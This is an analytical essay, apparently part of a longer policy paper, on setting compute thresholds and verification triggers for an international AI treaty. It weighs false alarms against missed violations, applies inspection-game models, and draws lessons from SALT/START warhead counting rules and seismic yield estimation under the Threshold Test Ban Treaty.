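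Heim and Koessler also describe thresholds that move automatically with the largest known training run, for instance by staying ten times below it. This suits a regulator that wants to monitor the frontier, but it could make a treaty with a fixed capability limit fail sooner. Suppose the largest run starts at 10^26 FLOP and quadruples each year, while efficiency triples. The threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP and rises to 1.6 × 10^26 after two years. A developer with typical efficiency training just below it would then have an effective compute of 1.4 × 10^27, which is over the limit even without secret methods. If the treaty stopped the largest runs from growing, the threshold would stay at 10^25 and, like any fixed threshold, would allow more capability as efficiency improved.

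### The cost of a low trigger

A lower trigger forces inspectors to look for smaller groups of chips. At half their peak speed, 100 H100 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about eight months. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 such chips, which need large cooling systems and draw about 10 megawatts. In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. A hundred chips fit inside a 12-metre shipping container and need only ordinary air conditioning to cool them.

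Power records don't solve the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the level at which 100 chips would operate. The trigger of 3.2 × 10^22 in the last row of the erosion table would be even harder to enforce, since 16 chips at full speed could reach it in a little over three weeks. A trigger low enough to cover the worst case can therefore be too low for inspectors to find the runs that exceed it.

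Low triggers also affect many more lawful developers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* counts over 200 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, up from only two in 2017. A trigger gives all of these developers a reason to raise K. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that developers already want to save compute, and that a legal threshold adds an incentive to find methods that stay below it. If so, an analyst who sets M from pre-treaty rates of progress will set it too low.

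### Can a threshold be just a first filter?

Hooker's more basic objection, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), is that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities appear at which scale. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a Cohere policy paper based on her essay, warns that thresholds may draw safety work away from more immediate harms. It recommends thresholds that change over time, along with other ways of choosing which models to examine.

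Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what a threshold is for. If it is only a first filter, tests of the model itself determine what the developer must do. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in such models first. The comparison of GPT-5 with Grok 4 suggests that this pattern has since weakened.

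Using the threshold as a filter works well when it catches a harmless model, because later tests can clear it. But if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, nobody tests it. A filter therefore needs a safety margin as much as a ban does, and Hooker's doubts about predicting K apply to both. A large margin is less of a burden with a filter, however. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that a registration rule covering too many companies mainly creates unnecessary paperwork, whereas rules that restrict models require carefully weighing benefits and drawbacks.

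A treaty could therefore use several triggers, with a larger margin for the lighter requirements. In the running example, it might require detailed declarations for runs above 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, require inspections above 1.1 × 10^25, and prohibit runs above 3.3 × 10^26. The rival's 10^25 FLOP run would need a detailed declaration but would fall just below the inspection threshold. How often these triggers would catch lawful runs or miss violations depends on how K varies between developers.

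Tiers work only if inspectors can safely wait until a model exists to test it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks that may be too late for the most dangerous systems. On that view, a treaty can't rely on inspectors to handle a run of 10^26 FLOP, and the prohibition itself needs the large margin.

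## Counting false alarms and missed violations

A trigger can raise a false alarm by flagging a lawful run, or miss a violation by failing to flag a run past the capability limit. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, a monograph that grew out of work on nuclear inspections, treat these as the two standard errors of a statistical test. Lowering the trigger reduces missed violations but increases false alarms.

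### What each trigger flags and misses

The table uses the running example's lognormal K one year into the treaty, which has a median of 3 and a 95th percentile of 93. The last column counts released models, all assumed to be lawful.

| M | Trigger | Chance that a run just below it is a violation | Models above it by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 50% | At least 2 |
| 93 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 5% | About 77 (51 to 119) |
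| 900 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 0.3% | Very roughly 110 to 220 |

The two models in the first row are Grok 3 and Grok 4. The middle figure is a forecast for 10^25 FLOP by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. The last row is based on Scher and colleagues' count of 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, with assumed growth of 70% a year since then, the rate in the 10^25 forecast.

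The forecast of 45 models above 10^25 by the end of 2025 has held up reasonably well. By the middle of that year, Epoch AI had found 33, plus 22 more that it couldn't rule out. Forecasts for larger runs now look too high. Kumar and Manning expected 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30. But Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26, and the largest run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26.

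Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies have been using a lot of compute for experiments to find better training methods. A high trigger would therefore raise fewer false alarms than forecasters expected, but would also be less useful, because developers are getting more capability from runs too small to reach it.

The counts also leave out many models. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because R1 is a post-trained version of V3, but an inspector would have to test both. Epoch AI also warns that the true number of models far below the frontier could easily be four times its projection.

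When the trigger is near 10^25, a small change in M affects many developers. Halving M from 93 to about 46 would double the trigger and put nine of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, including GPT-4, below it. It would also raise the chance of a violation in a run just below the trigger from 5% to nearly 10%.

The share of violations the treaty misses depends on both that percentage and the number of runs of each size. Suppose 100 developers each declare one run: 60 declare 10^24 FLOP, 30 declare 10^25 and 10 declare 10^26. If K follows the same curve for all of them, the chance of a violation is 0.3% for each of the smallest runs, 4.7% for each of the middle ones and 28% for each of the largest, so the expected total is about four violations.

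| M | Runs flagged | Violations caught | Lawful runs flagged | Flags that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% | – |
| 93 | 10 | 64% | 8% | 28% |
| 900 | 40 | 96% | 37% | 11% |

With a 95th-percentile margin, the treaty misses more than a third of the violations. Each run of 10^25 FLOP is probably lawful, but there are 30 of them, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one is a violation is 76%. (The curve describes a rival that might be hiding something, so it probably overstates the danger from ordinary companies.)

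### Why most alarms would be false

Violations may be much rarer than that. Suppose 2% of 1,000 runs are violations, and the test catches 95% of them but also flags 20% of lawful runs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Lawful runs | 196 | 784 | 980 |
| Total | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 215 flagged runs, or about 9%, are violations. The test is fairly accurate, but lawful runs outnumber violations 49 to 1, so even a modest error rate on lawful runs produces most of the flags. If only 0.2% of runs were violations, fewer than 1% of flagged runs would be violations.

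The test is much better at clearing runs, since only one of the 785 unflagged runs is a violation. But a government that treated every flag as proof of cheating would make about ten false accusations for each true one.

### Weighing the errors by their costs

Let p be the chance that a run is a violation, V the cost of missing a violation and F the cost of a false alarm. Flagging the run is worthwhile if the expected cost of ignoring it is greater than the expected cost of flagging it:

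p × V > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + V).

If a false alarm and a missed violation are equally harmful, the treaty should flag any run that is more likely than not to be a violation. If a missed violation is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the treaty should flag any run with more than a 1% chance of being one.

Every margin therefore implies how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, whether or not the negotiators discussed it. In the running example, an M of 3 implies that a miss is no worse than a false alarm, an M of 93 that it is 19 times as bad, and an M of 900 about 300 times. Ministers may find it easier to say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss than to choose a percentile.

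Those who fear a catastrophe can argue that 300 is far too low. If a single undetected model could do irreversible harm on a huge scale, almost any number of unnecessary inspections would be better than missing it. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) gives two more arguments for strictness in arms control: a government that wrongly believes a treaty has removed a threat is less likely to develop other defences, and countries may be more likely to cheat if cheating can't be detected.

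The case against a very low trigger is that the harm from false alarms adds up. If each false accusation has a 1% chance of making some government leave and ending the treaty, the treaty has only a 14% chance of surviving all 196 in the example, and a collapsed treaty catches no violations. F must include that loss. Officials may also stop acting on alarms that are nearly always false, and lawful developers have to show inspectors their commercial secrets for no benefit.

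*Verification*, a book from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, criticises both enthusiasts in the nuclear debate who offered reassurance because satellites could supposedly read licence plates and "professional fear-mongers" who invented bizarre ways to cheat. Analysts risk false reassurance if they rely only on the central estimate, and exaggerated fears if they keep adding worst cases.

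A treaty can set a low standard of evidence for looking more closely at a run and a high one for accusing someone. The arguments for strictness are strongest in the first decision, and the arguments against it are strongest in the second.

### Inspecting first and accusing later

If crossing the trigger leads only to an inspection, a false alarm results in a visit and some loss of secrecy rather than a diplomatic crisis. F is then much smaller, so the same rule justifies a much lower trigger.

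Suppose inspectors examine all 215 flagged runs, correctly identify 90% of the violations and wrongly condemn 2% of the lawful runs. They would make about 17 true accusations and 4 false ones, so about 81% of accusations would be right. If each false accusation has a 1% chance of ending the treaty, inspection raises the treaty's chance of surviving from 14% to 96%. But the two stages together catch 86% of violations, compared with 95% for flagging alone.

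This works only if the second stage uses a different kind of evidence. An inspector who estimated K again from the same public rates of progress would usually repeat the first error. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes alternatives, including tests of the model, interviews, whistleblower programmes and re-running part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Re-running the work mostly checks the declaration, so it reveals little about K. Tests of the finished model measure its capability directly, and a whistleblower may know about a secret training method.

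Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that such tests shouldn't be the main threshold because they can't cover every risk. This matters less in the second stage, where inspectors only need to determine whether one model exceeds a defined limit, although passing a test doesn't prove that the model is harmless.

Inspectors also have limited time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of about 40 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2027 and 48 in 2028. A threshold that stayed at a tenth of the largest run's compute would capture a steady 15 or so a year, but it would rise as runs grew, letting capability pass a fixed limit.

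Responses can become more severe as the evidence grows. The three-tier scheme's triggers for declarations, inspections and prohibition correspond to chances of 0.3%, 5% and 50%, and a formal accusation might require 95%. In the example, a failed inspection raises the chance to 81%, which would justify a suspension and more tests but not yet an accusation. (These percentages are illustrations, and a real treaty would have to derive them from the cost of each step.)

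Proposals for AI treaties cover detection more than the response to a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, end their analysis when inspectors find a violation and leave open what response would deter one. One possible response is much tighter surveillance, which *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) gives as a reason to end its mathematical model once inspectors catch a violator.

### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

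American governments argued for years about how much undetected cheating an arms treaty could tolerate. In the late 1970s, the Carter administration defended SALT II, which would have limited long-range nuclear weapons, as adequately verifiable. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* describes an official report that conceded some cheating might go unnoticed. The report maintained that the United States would discover any violation large enough to change the nuclear balance, and would do so in time to respond, for example by expanding its arsenal. The Heritage Foundation objected that the Soviet Union could still evade part of the agreement.

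The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" with "effective" verification. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* calls this a stricter test that emphasized on-site inspection. But Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, explained in 1988 that effective verification meant detecting any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit. By that definition, effective verification also tolerated small violations.

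Either standard would make the size of a violation matter. In the running example, a training run just below the trigger of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a 5% chance of exceeding the capability limit, but only a 0.3% chance of exceeding it tenfold in effective compute. If governments decided that only a tenfold excess was significant, they could raise the trigger to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, where a run just below it would have a 5% chance of a significant violation.

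That decision would be hard to justify for AI. A tenfold excess is worth about eight months of recent progress, and after the Zero Energy results, it isn't safe to assume that such an excess is harmless. There is also less time to respond, because a country can start using a finished model immediately, whereas it needs years to build enough extra missiles to change the nuclear balance.

Verification also serves states that comply. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) explains that the 1991 START Treaty's monitoring system was designed to build confidence in compliance. Frequent false alarms would undermine that confidence.

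### How the rival responds to the test

The base-rate calculation treats the 2% as fixed, but the rival can read the treaty and decide whether to break it. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned some of the first work. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, point out that the inspected party may also manipulate the data to hide a violation.

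Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, starts with a simple version. A rival gains g from an undetected violation, suffers a sanction s if inspectors detect it, and gets zero if it complies. If inspectors miss a violation with probability β, the rival does better by complying when

β < s / (s + g).

If the gain g from a violation is four times the sanction s, inspectors must miss fewer than 20% of violations to deter a rival. If g is 40 times s, they must miss fewer than 2.4%. A test that catches 95% of violations would therefore deter a rival in the first case but not in the second. As Avenhaus and Krieger's book explains, the best inspection plan against a determined violator can depend on technical quantities alone, but deterrence also depends on political values such as g and s. A government that believes advanced AI will decide who dominates the next century may set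 g very high.

False alarms make compliance less attractive, because a lawful state may be punished anyway. If inspectors wrongly accuse a lawful state with probability α, and each accusation costs it f, the condition becomes

β < (s − α × f) / (s + g).

If the gain from a violation is four times the loss from the sanction, the false-alarm rate is 20%, and a false accusation does half as much harm as the sanction, then accounting for false alarms lowers the highest acceptable miss rate from 20% to 18%.

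False alarms also create a problem for the inspecting side. If it were sure the rival was complying, it would prefer not to verify at all, because verification could produce only false alarms. But the rival would then have every reason to cheat. When a violation would pay if nobody checked but not if somebody did, Avenhaus shows that the two sides settle into a mixture in which the rival violates with probability

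1 / (1 + R × (1 − β) / α),

where R is how much the inspecting side saves by catching a violation, divided by what a false alarm costs it. With an R of 10, a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, the answer is 2.1%, almost exactly the base rate assumed earlier. Halving the false-alarm rate would cut violations to about 1%, because the rival would know that inspectors had less reason to skip a check.

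The inspecting side can do better by giving up its discretion. It commits publicly to verifying every time and announces the false-alarm rate it will accept, which Avenhaus calls inspector leadership. It chooses the lowest rate at which the rival does at least as well by complying, and in the model the rival then complies. *Inspector Leadership* (2009) notes that avoiding false alarms is in both sides' interest. For an AI treaty, this favours automatically inspecting every run above the trigger. Inspections would also be less insulting, since everyone with a large enough run would get one.

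However, a rival can keep its runs just below a published trigger. Besides fine-tuning and extra computation when the model runs, *Beyond Training* (2026) lists reusing parts of other models and expanding an existing one as ways to reach frontier capability below a trigger. If these and other methods let a determined rival raise its typical K from 3 to 9, the chance that a run just below the trigger of 1.1 × 10^25 is a violation rises from 5% to 13%. Lawful developers would also keep runs just below the trigger to avoid inspections, so run size alone wouldn't distinguish them from evaders.

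Inspectors could check some runs below the trigger at random. Avenhaus applies the same idea to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport, where the best chance of checking a passenger equals the fare divided by the fine. If the fine is 30 times the fare, inspectors need to check only one passenger in 30. A treaty would require a much higher rate of checks if the rival's gain from a violation is larger than any available sanction. When the gain is four times the sanction, inspectors would have to check at least 80% of the runs, even if they caught every violation in the runs they checked.

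Earlier inspections can reduce what a violator gains. In another of Avenhaus's models, the gain grows steadily until inspectors detect the violation. If a full year of undetected use would be worth four times the sanction, a rival gains nothing by cheating when it expects inspectors to catch it within three months. A fast but imperfect test might deter a violation better than a thorough one at the end of the year. This applies only if the gain builds up gradually, and a rival that wanted a model for one large cyberattack could get most of the benefit in the first week.

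## How nuclear treaties chose between estimates and worst cases

The United States and the Soviet Union also had to limit things they couldn't see. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but can't show how many warheads the missile carries, and nobody outside a test site can directly observe the power of an underground explosion. For missiles, the two governments mostly used counting rules, which assigned each missile an agreed number of warheads regardless of how many it carried. For explosions, American analysts estimated the power from a distance, which led to a decade of accusations that were probably false.

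### Counting missiles by type

By the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, allowed each side 1,200 launchers for such missiles. Once a country had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more separately aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if the country had also flown it with only one. Launchers followed the same rule, so if one silo had ever held such a missile, every silo of that type counted toward the limit.

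At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, silos for older missiles looked much like silos for new ones. In SALT II, the Soviet Union agreed to count all of them as silos for the new missiles. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that both countries kept to its terms until 1986.

The START I treaty (1991) went further and limited warheads, to 6,000 on each side. It assigned a number of warheads to every existing type of missile. Each Soviet SS-18 counted as ten, so the 308 SS-18s listed in the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the treaty's data added 3,080 to the Soviet total. START I let the two countries lower the number for some types, but the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* explains that the SS-18's number could not change.

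SALT II listed the largest number of warheads that each country had tested on each type. Comparing that list with START I shows how often the later treaty used the worst case:

| Missile | Most warheads tested by May 1979 | Warheads counted under START I |
|---|---|---|
| SS-17 (Soviet) | 4 | 4 |
| SS-18 (Soviet) | 10 | 10 |
| SS-19 (Soviet) | 6 | 6 |
| SS-N-18 (Soviet) | 7 | 3 |
| Minuteman III (US) | 7 | 3 |
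| Poseidon (US) | 14 | 10 |
| Trident I (US) | 7 | 8 |

The three land-based Soviet missiles were counted as carrying the most warheads they had been tested with. Minuteman III was counted as carrying three, the most the United States had deployed on it, although it had flown with seven. Trident I's count rose from seven to eight, so even for missiles, the largest number seen so far wasn't always the largest possible.

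### Why both sides could accept the worst case

A country could hardly rely on a new arrangement of warheads without flight-testing it, and the other side could watch the test. START I made watching easier by requiring the testing country to broadcast the missile's in-flight measurements without encryption or jamming, and then hand over the recordings. Each side could exempt up to eleven flights a year. A missile could also go through the manoeuvre for releasing a warhead without releasing one, so START I counted each such manoeuvre as a warhead.

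Physical size set another limit. A missile can lift only so much, and each warhead has some minimum weight. SALT II barred both countries from fitting a multiple-warhead missile with warheads lighter than the lightest they had already tested on it, since lighter ones would leave room for more. START I turned the same idea into a formula for most new types:

minimum count = 0.4 × (weight the missile can deliver) / (weight of the lightest warhead tested on a new type),

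rounded down. If a missile could deliver 4,100 kilograms and the lightest warhead weighed 200, the formula would give 8.2, and the missile would count as at least eight warheads even if it had only ever flown with three. START I also banned any missile with more than ten.

The missile rules applied equally to both countries. Each could count the other's missiles as full without trusting its account of what was inside them or accusing it of lying. Under START I, inspectors could also look inside selected missiles to confirm that they held no more warheads than the agreed number. Such a ceiling is much stronger than anything an analyst can get from declared compute, because it combines an observed maximum, a physical limit and a direct check.

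### What counting by type cost

START I's warhead counts became much higher than the number deployed once the Cold War ended and both countries began removing warheads from their missiles. *New START* (Pifer, 2010) gives the figures from the last data exchange, in July 2009. START I attributed more than 5,900 warheads to the United States, which deployed about 2,200, and almost 3,900 to Russia, which most analysts thought deployed 2,600 to 2,700. The count was about 2.7 times the number deployed for the United States and 1.5 times the estimated number for Russia. Part of the American excess came from bombers and submarines that by then carried only conventional weapons.

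START I limited the credit a country got for removing warheads from its missiles. Each side could lower the number of warheads counted on its missiles by up to 1,250 in total. If it lowered the count for a missile type by more than two warheads per missile, it had to destroy the platforms that held the warheads and replace them with new ones.

New START, which the two countries signed in 2010, replaced attribution with actual counts for missiles. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads, and a missile carrying three counted as three even if it had room for eight. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, inspectors counted the reentry vehicles (the casings that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere) and could use radiation detectors to confirm that any other object on the missile wasn't nuclear.

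This was more accurate, but it measured only what was on the missiles at the time. Pifer estimated that if Russia cheated, the United States could put stored warheads back on its missiles and have more than 3,000 deployed within months. The old attribution rule had counted much of that capacity. A test of a finished AI model has a similar weakness, because the developer can improve the model afterwards.

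Counting actual warheads also required inspectors. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Without inspections, each side could still count the other's launchers from space but had to estimate how many warheads those launchers held. A count by type would have been less affected by the loss of inspectors, because it depends mostly on past flight tests and the number of missiles.

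### Why a bomber counted as one warhead

START I, however, counted bombers at less than full capacity, so caution was not the negotiators' only aim. The treaty let the United States equip a bomber with up to 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles but counted each of the first 150 such bombers as ten warheads. Soviet bombers could carry up to 16, and each of the first 180 counted as eight. A bomber without these missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry, so 95 American B-1 bombers added 95 warheads to the total.

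These discounts allowed the United States up to 1,500 uncounted cruise missiles (150 bombers with ten each) and the Soviet Union up to 1,440 (180 with eight each). Such similar allowances suggest that the discounts came from negotiation rather than from two independent attempts to measure bombers. The United States had more to gain in practice, since it had 574 heavy bombers when the countries compiled their data and the Soviet Union had 162.

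The discount also had a strategic rationale. Pifer explains that the United States had long pressed for lenient treatment of bombers because they are slower than missiles, their crews can turn back, and they have to get past air defences. Bombers are therefore less useful for a surprise attack, and a treaty meant to reduce the risk of one could reasonably count a warhead on a missile more heavily than one on a bomber. But the total then depends partly on how dangerous the two governments thought each weapon was, so it is no longer an upper limit on how many weapons exist.

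New START counted every nuclear-armed bomber as one warhead. Neither the United States nor Russia normally kept nuclear weapons on board its bombers, so an actual count would have been zero. Pifer calls the choice of one "somewhat arbitrary". The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* objected that the rule would let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads above the 1,550 ceiling, particularly since the treaty had dropped START I's limits of 16 and 20 cruise missiles per bomber. The arithmetic supports this objection, since fifty bombers with 16 cruise missiles each would carry 800 weapons but count as 50. How much this mattered depends on how threatening one considers bombers, but 1,550 was not the most warheads Russia could use.

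### Estimating the power of an explosion

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. This limit also came from bargaining. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and that Richard Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets replied, Henry Kissinger raised the American offer to 150 because he had learned overnight that the secretary of defense would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of the three limits.

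An underground explosion shakes the earth much as an earthquake does. Analysts measure the waves at many distant stations and average the results into a magnitude, M. They then convert magnitude into yield, the energy of the explosion, with a formula of the form

M = A + B × log(q) + b,

where q is the yield in kilotons, the logarithm is to base 10, and A and B are constants fitted to past explosions of known yield. The last term, b, corrects for differences between test sites. American analysts had fitted A and B mainly to tests in Nevada, with some French tests in the Sahara, so for Nevada b was zero.

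For the Soviet Union, b was not zero, because the same bomb would produce a larger seismic magnitude at the main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, than in Nevada. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, attributes the difference to the rock beneath the two sites. Nevada lies in a geologically young region where the deep rock is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy. The Kazakh site sits on old, cold, solid rock that transmits the waves strongly.

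An analyst who leaves out b overestimates the yield by a factor of 10^(b/B). With a slope B of 0.75 and an offset b of 0.35,

10^(0.35 / 0.75) = 10^0.47 ≈ 2.9.

A lawful Soviet test of 100 kilotons would then appear to be about 290 kilotons. The error is large because the formula relates magnitude to the logarithm of yield, so a small offset in magnitude multiplies the estimated yield.

American officials had seen such an error on their own territory. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island. The formula fitted to Nevada tests put the yield at 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the actual figure.

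### Half a correction

Both countries began observing the treaty in 1976, although neither had ratified it. The US Air Force, which ran the monitoring network, soon reported Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration protested privately. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction for geology. But van der Vink and Paine report that the panel recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure it would not underestimate a Soviet test.

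The half-correction built a safety margin into a figure that officials then used as an estimate. If the true offset was 0.35 and the analysts subtracted 0.175, they would still have overestimated every yield by a factor of 1.7. A Soviet test exactly at the limit would have looked like a 257-kiloton test, and any test above about 88 kilotons would, on average, have looked like a violation. The panel had reduced the risk of missing a violation by accepting many more false alarms, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

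Officials also misused the uncertainty in the measurements. Analysts described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings from a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. That was possible, but van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of producing a reading that low. In 1988 the director of the US arms control agency testified that the government could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave that as the reason for calling violations likely.

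A cheat couldn't rely on low readings either. If the factor of two came entirely from random error, a 200-kiloton test would have about a 21% chance of reading below 150 kilotons, and five such tests would have about a 1 in 2,600 chance of all reading below it. This calculation doesn't apply to the geological offset, which affected every Soviet test in the same direction. Combining three independent kinds of seismic measurement would have cut the random error from a factor of two to a factor of 1.5, but it would not have reduced the offset.

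In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment reported that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. About as many American tests also appeared to exceed the limit when analysts measured them the same way. Such readings are expected when a country tests near the limit, because roughly half of all 150-kiloton tests will read slightly high. Every Soviet and American reading fell within the 90% confidence range for tests of 150 kilotons or less, and the agency cited statistical studies that found the Soviet record consistent with compliance.

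In response to the geological argument, the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* said that nobody could be confident of the correction, but that tests in one area could be compared accurately with one another because they all shared the same offset. It also said that the pattern of tests at the Shagan River site strongly suggested cheating. The points about the correction and the shared offset are sound, but comparing the tests with one another shows only which was larger. An analyst needs the true yield of at least one test to tell whether any of them exceeded 150 kilotons.

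Such yields began to appear in 1989, when a Soviet journal listed many past tests. A Norwegian station had recorded one type of wave from four of the more recent tests, and Van der Vink and Paine found that all four readings matched the published yields to within 30%. This supports the case for compliance, though there were only four tests and the Soviets supplied the yields. Van der Vink had directed the 1988 study, so his two accounts aren't independent, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. They argue that the administration was trying to avoid a complete test ban. Even if they are wrong about that, American tests looked no more compliant than Soviet ones, which would still need explaining.

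### Measuring next to the explosion

The Office of Technology Assessment thought calibration would reduce the uncertainty more than anything else. If analysts knew the yields of even a few explosions at a Soviet site, they could work out b for that site and apply it to all the other explosions there. The agency estimated that calibration and better use of the seismic data could bring the uncertainty down to a factor of about 1.3, matching the uncertainty at Nevada.

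The 1974 treaty had provided for this. On ratification, each country would have given the other the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area. But the Senate held back partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately, and without ratification the data that would have improved the measurements didn't arrive until June 1988. (Many experts doubted the value of yields that the Soviet Union reported about itself, since the treaty gave the United States no way to check them.)

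Ronald Reagan wanted to use a method called CORRTEX instead. Engineers lowered an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. As the shock wave crushed the cable, instruments recorded how quickly it shortened, which gave the speed of the shock wave and, from that, the yield. The administration put the uncertainty at a factor of 1.3, but the method required knowing exactly where the bomb and the cable were. At yields near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre changed the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

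In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear test at the other's site. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX put the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent violation by the United States. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations, which used the kind of equipment American officials had called unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. American officials replied that the yield was clearly below the limit. They were probably right, because a reading of 163 from a 140-kiloton test is well within a factor of 1.3, but they had been less forgiving of high readings from Soviet tests.

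The experiment led to a new protocol in 1990. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the protocol provided for seismic monitoring of tests planned above 50 kilotons, along with measurement close to the explosion. That February, the US government had stopped calling Soviet violations "likely" and said only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. The treaty took effect on 11 December 1990. The last Soviet test had taken place seven weeks earlier, so American inspectors never used the new rules on a Soviet test.

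### What carries over to declared compute

The analyst in the running example has the same kind of problem as the American seismologists. On a logarithmic scale, effective compute is

log(E) = log(C) + log(K).

An analyst who knows a rival's declared compute, C, still has to guess its efficiency, K, just as seismologists who knew a Soviet test's magnitude had to guess the offset for Soviet rock to calculate the yield. More precise measurements of magnitude or compute don't remove the guess. Adding a hundred distant seismic stations would have produced the same inflated yields, and an inspector who verified all of the rival's 10^25 FLOP would know no more about K.

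Soviet rock gave a stronger signal per kiloton than Nevada's, so Americans who ignored the difference saw violations that probably hadn't happened. An analyst who ignores a rival's high K will make the opposite mistake and miss real violations.

But an analyst who corrects for K with a large safety margin can repeat the mistake of the 1980s. With the 99th-percentile margin of 390, the ceiling on the rival's effective compute is almost four times the treaty's limit, yet the chance that the rival has broken the treaty is only about 5%. An official who announced a "likely" violation because the ceiling exceeded the limit would be treating a failure to rule out a violation as evidence of one. The Air Force panel's caution might have been reasonable for choosing which tests to examine more closely, but it was a poor basis for an accusation.

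Counting rules avoid this because both sides accept the worst case before anyone applies it. An AI treaty could use a similar rule, perhaps counting every declared FLOP as 93 reference FLOP, the 95th-percentile margin after one year. The rival's run would then count as 9.3 × 10^26 reference FLOP, whatever the true value of K. Nobody would have to accuse the rival of hiding anything, and the treaty's limit would become a limit on declared compute.

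But the overcount would be far larger than under START I, which overstated the American arsenal by a factor of 2.7. A typical developer with a K of 3 would count as having 31 times its real effective compute. The United States and the Soviet Union also had broadly similar missiles, so the same rule affected them about equally. A single compute multiplier would instead favour whichever country had the more efficient methods, because it could build a better model within the same FLOP limit. A country with many chips and weaker methods would probably ask for a concession, much as the United States did for its bombers. The agreed number would then partly reflect bargaining power, and an analyst would have to work out how much before treating it as a ceiling.

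### Where the comparison breaks down

Negotiators could count a missile at its maximum because they knew what that was, but they have no known maximum for K. The closest equivalent of a flight test would be for inspectors to measure both the compute and the capability of a finished model. A treaty could then assign a developer the highest K it had ever shown in such a test, which would stop it from claiming to have become less efficient. But a developer can try out a new training method in an ordinary data centre, where outsiders have nothing to observe, and its first full-scale run with that method might break the treaty. It would also have a reason to keep its best methods out of any run that inspectors measured.

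Training compute also has no equivalent of the weight limit. START I's negotiators could divide the weight a missile could deliver by the weight of a warhead to get a maximum number of warheads, such as eight. No comparable calculation gives the most capability that 10^25 FLOP can produce, because the only known minimum for the compute needed in training is far too small to be useful. Trident I exceeded its earlier maximum by one warhead, but a new training method could exceed Magic's 127-fold advantage by a factor of two or ten.

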